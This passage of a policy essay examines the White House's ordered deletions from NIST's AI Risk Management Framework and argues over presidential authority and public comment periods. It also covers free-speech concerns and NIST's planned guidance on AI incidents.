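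NIST also plans guidance on AI incidents. More than 400 people attended a workshop on the subject in May 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists future work, including an update to the agency's cybersecurity advice on incidents, new resources for model developers, and ways to share information. The UC Berkeley researchers had asked for incident reporting in 2021. NIST attributes the new work to the Action Plan, so the White House may have advanced one of Berkeley's requests even though it also ordered the deletions.

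The deletions do not seem to have discouraged commenters in general, though civil-rights groups may have reacted differently. NIST received about 400 submissions on the security of AI agents, according to the March slides, nearly five times as many as on the draft generative AI profile.

### Whether the White House may decide what the guidance covers

A supporter of the White House could reasonably argue that an election is a better guide to what the public wants than submissions from unelected commenters, many of them organisations with policy staff. Voters choose the president, who runs the executive branch, including NIST. Companies and trade associations sent nearly half of the submissions on the generative AI profile.

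President Biden also decided what NIST wrote about, since he ordered the work that led to the generative AI profile and the misuse guidance. If he could do that, it is hard to explain why Trump can't. One possible answer is that Trump ordered NIST to remove specific references, which leaves commenters much less to argue about than Biden did when he set the subjects and let them argue about what NIST should say. But Biden's order closed off a question too, because a commenter who thought NIST should write nothing on generative AI had no chance of success.

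The free-speech argument also deserves serious consideration. If a government agency lists misinformation as a risk, and courts or customers treat the agency's advice as a standard of reasonable care, a company may block lawful opinions to protect itself. Voluntary guidance can therefore restrict speech without an official ordering it. The argument is weak for version 1.0, which contains so little about misinformation, but it would be stronger for the generative AI profile.

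The White House was more open about the deletions it ordered than NIST had been about some of its own. The White House published the instruction and its reason, while NIST never explained, for example, why it removed misalignment from the profile's list of risks.

NIST has always presented the AI RMF as more than the view of one administration, and calls it a "consensus resource". That description helped persuade companies to use the framework, but it will be misleading if NIST changes the text on White House orders and publishes it without consulting those companies. Congress also required NIST to work with outside organisations, though not to hold a comment period for each update.

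Publishing a draft for comment would help even people who support the deletions. Commenters on earlier drafts found a sentence that contradicted the rest of the text, a risk missing from NIST's list, and categories that mixed unrelated subjects. Commenters would probably also notice if NIST misquoted the standard on safety, or removed advice about consulting nurses because it contained the word "diverse".

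The effect on commenters is harder to predict. Small groups already had reasons to prefer working on binding laws, and they would have another if a sentence they had fought for was deleted under an instruction they had no chance to answer. Large companies can afford to keep commenting, so if others gave up, the submissions would become even less representative.

The case for presidential authority is strong, but it justifies only the instruction, not revising the framework without a public draft. NIST could follow the instruction and still take public comment by publishing the revised framework as a draft, stating that the three subjects are not open for discussion, and asking whether it has deleted the right passages. It allowed 39 days for comments on the attack taxonomy and could have held several comment periods of that length in the 16 months since the instruction. NIST has not said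 whether it will hold one.
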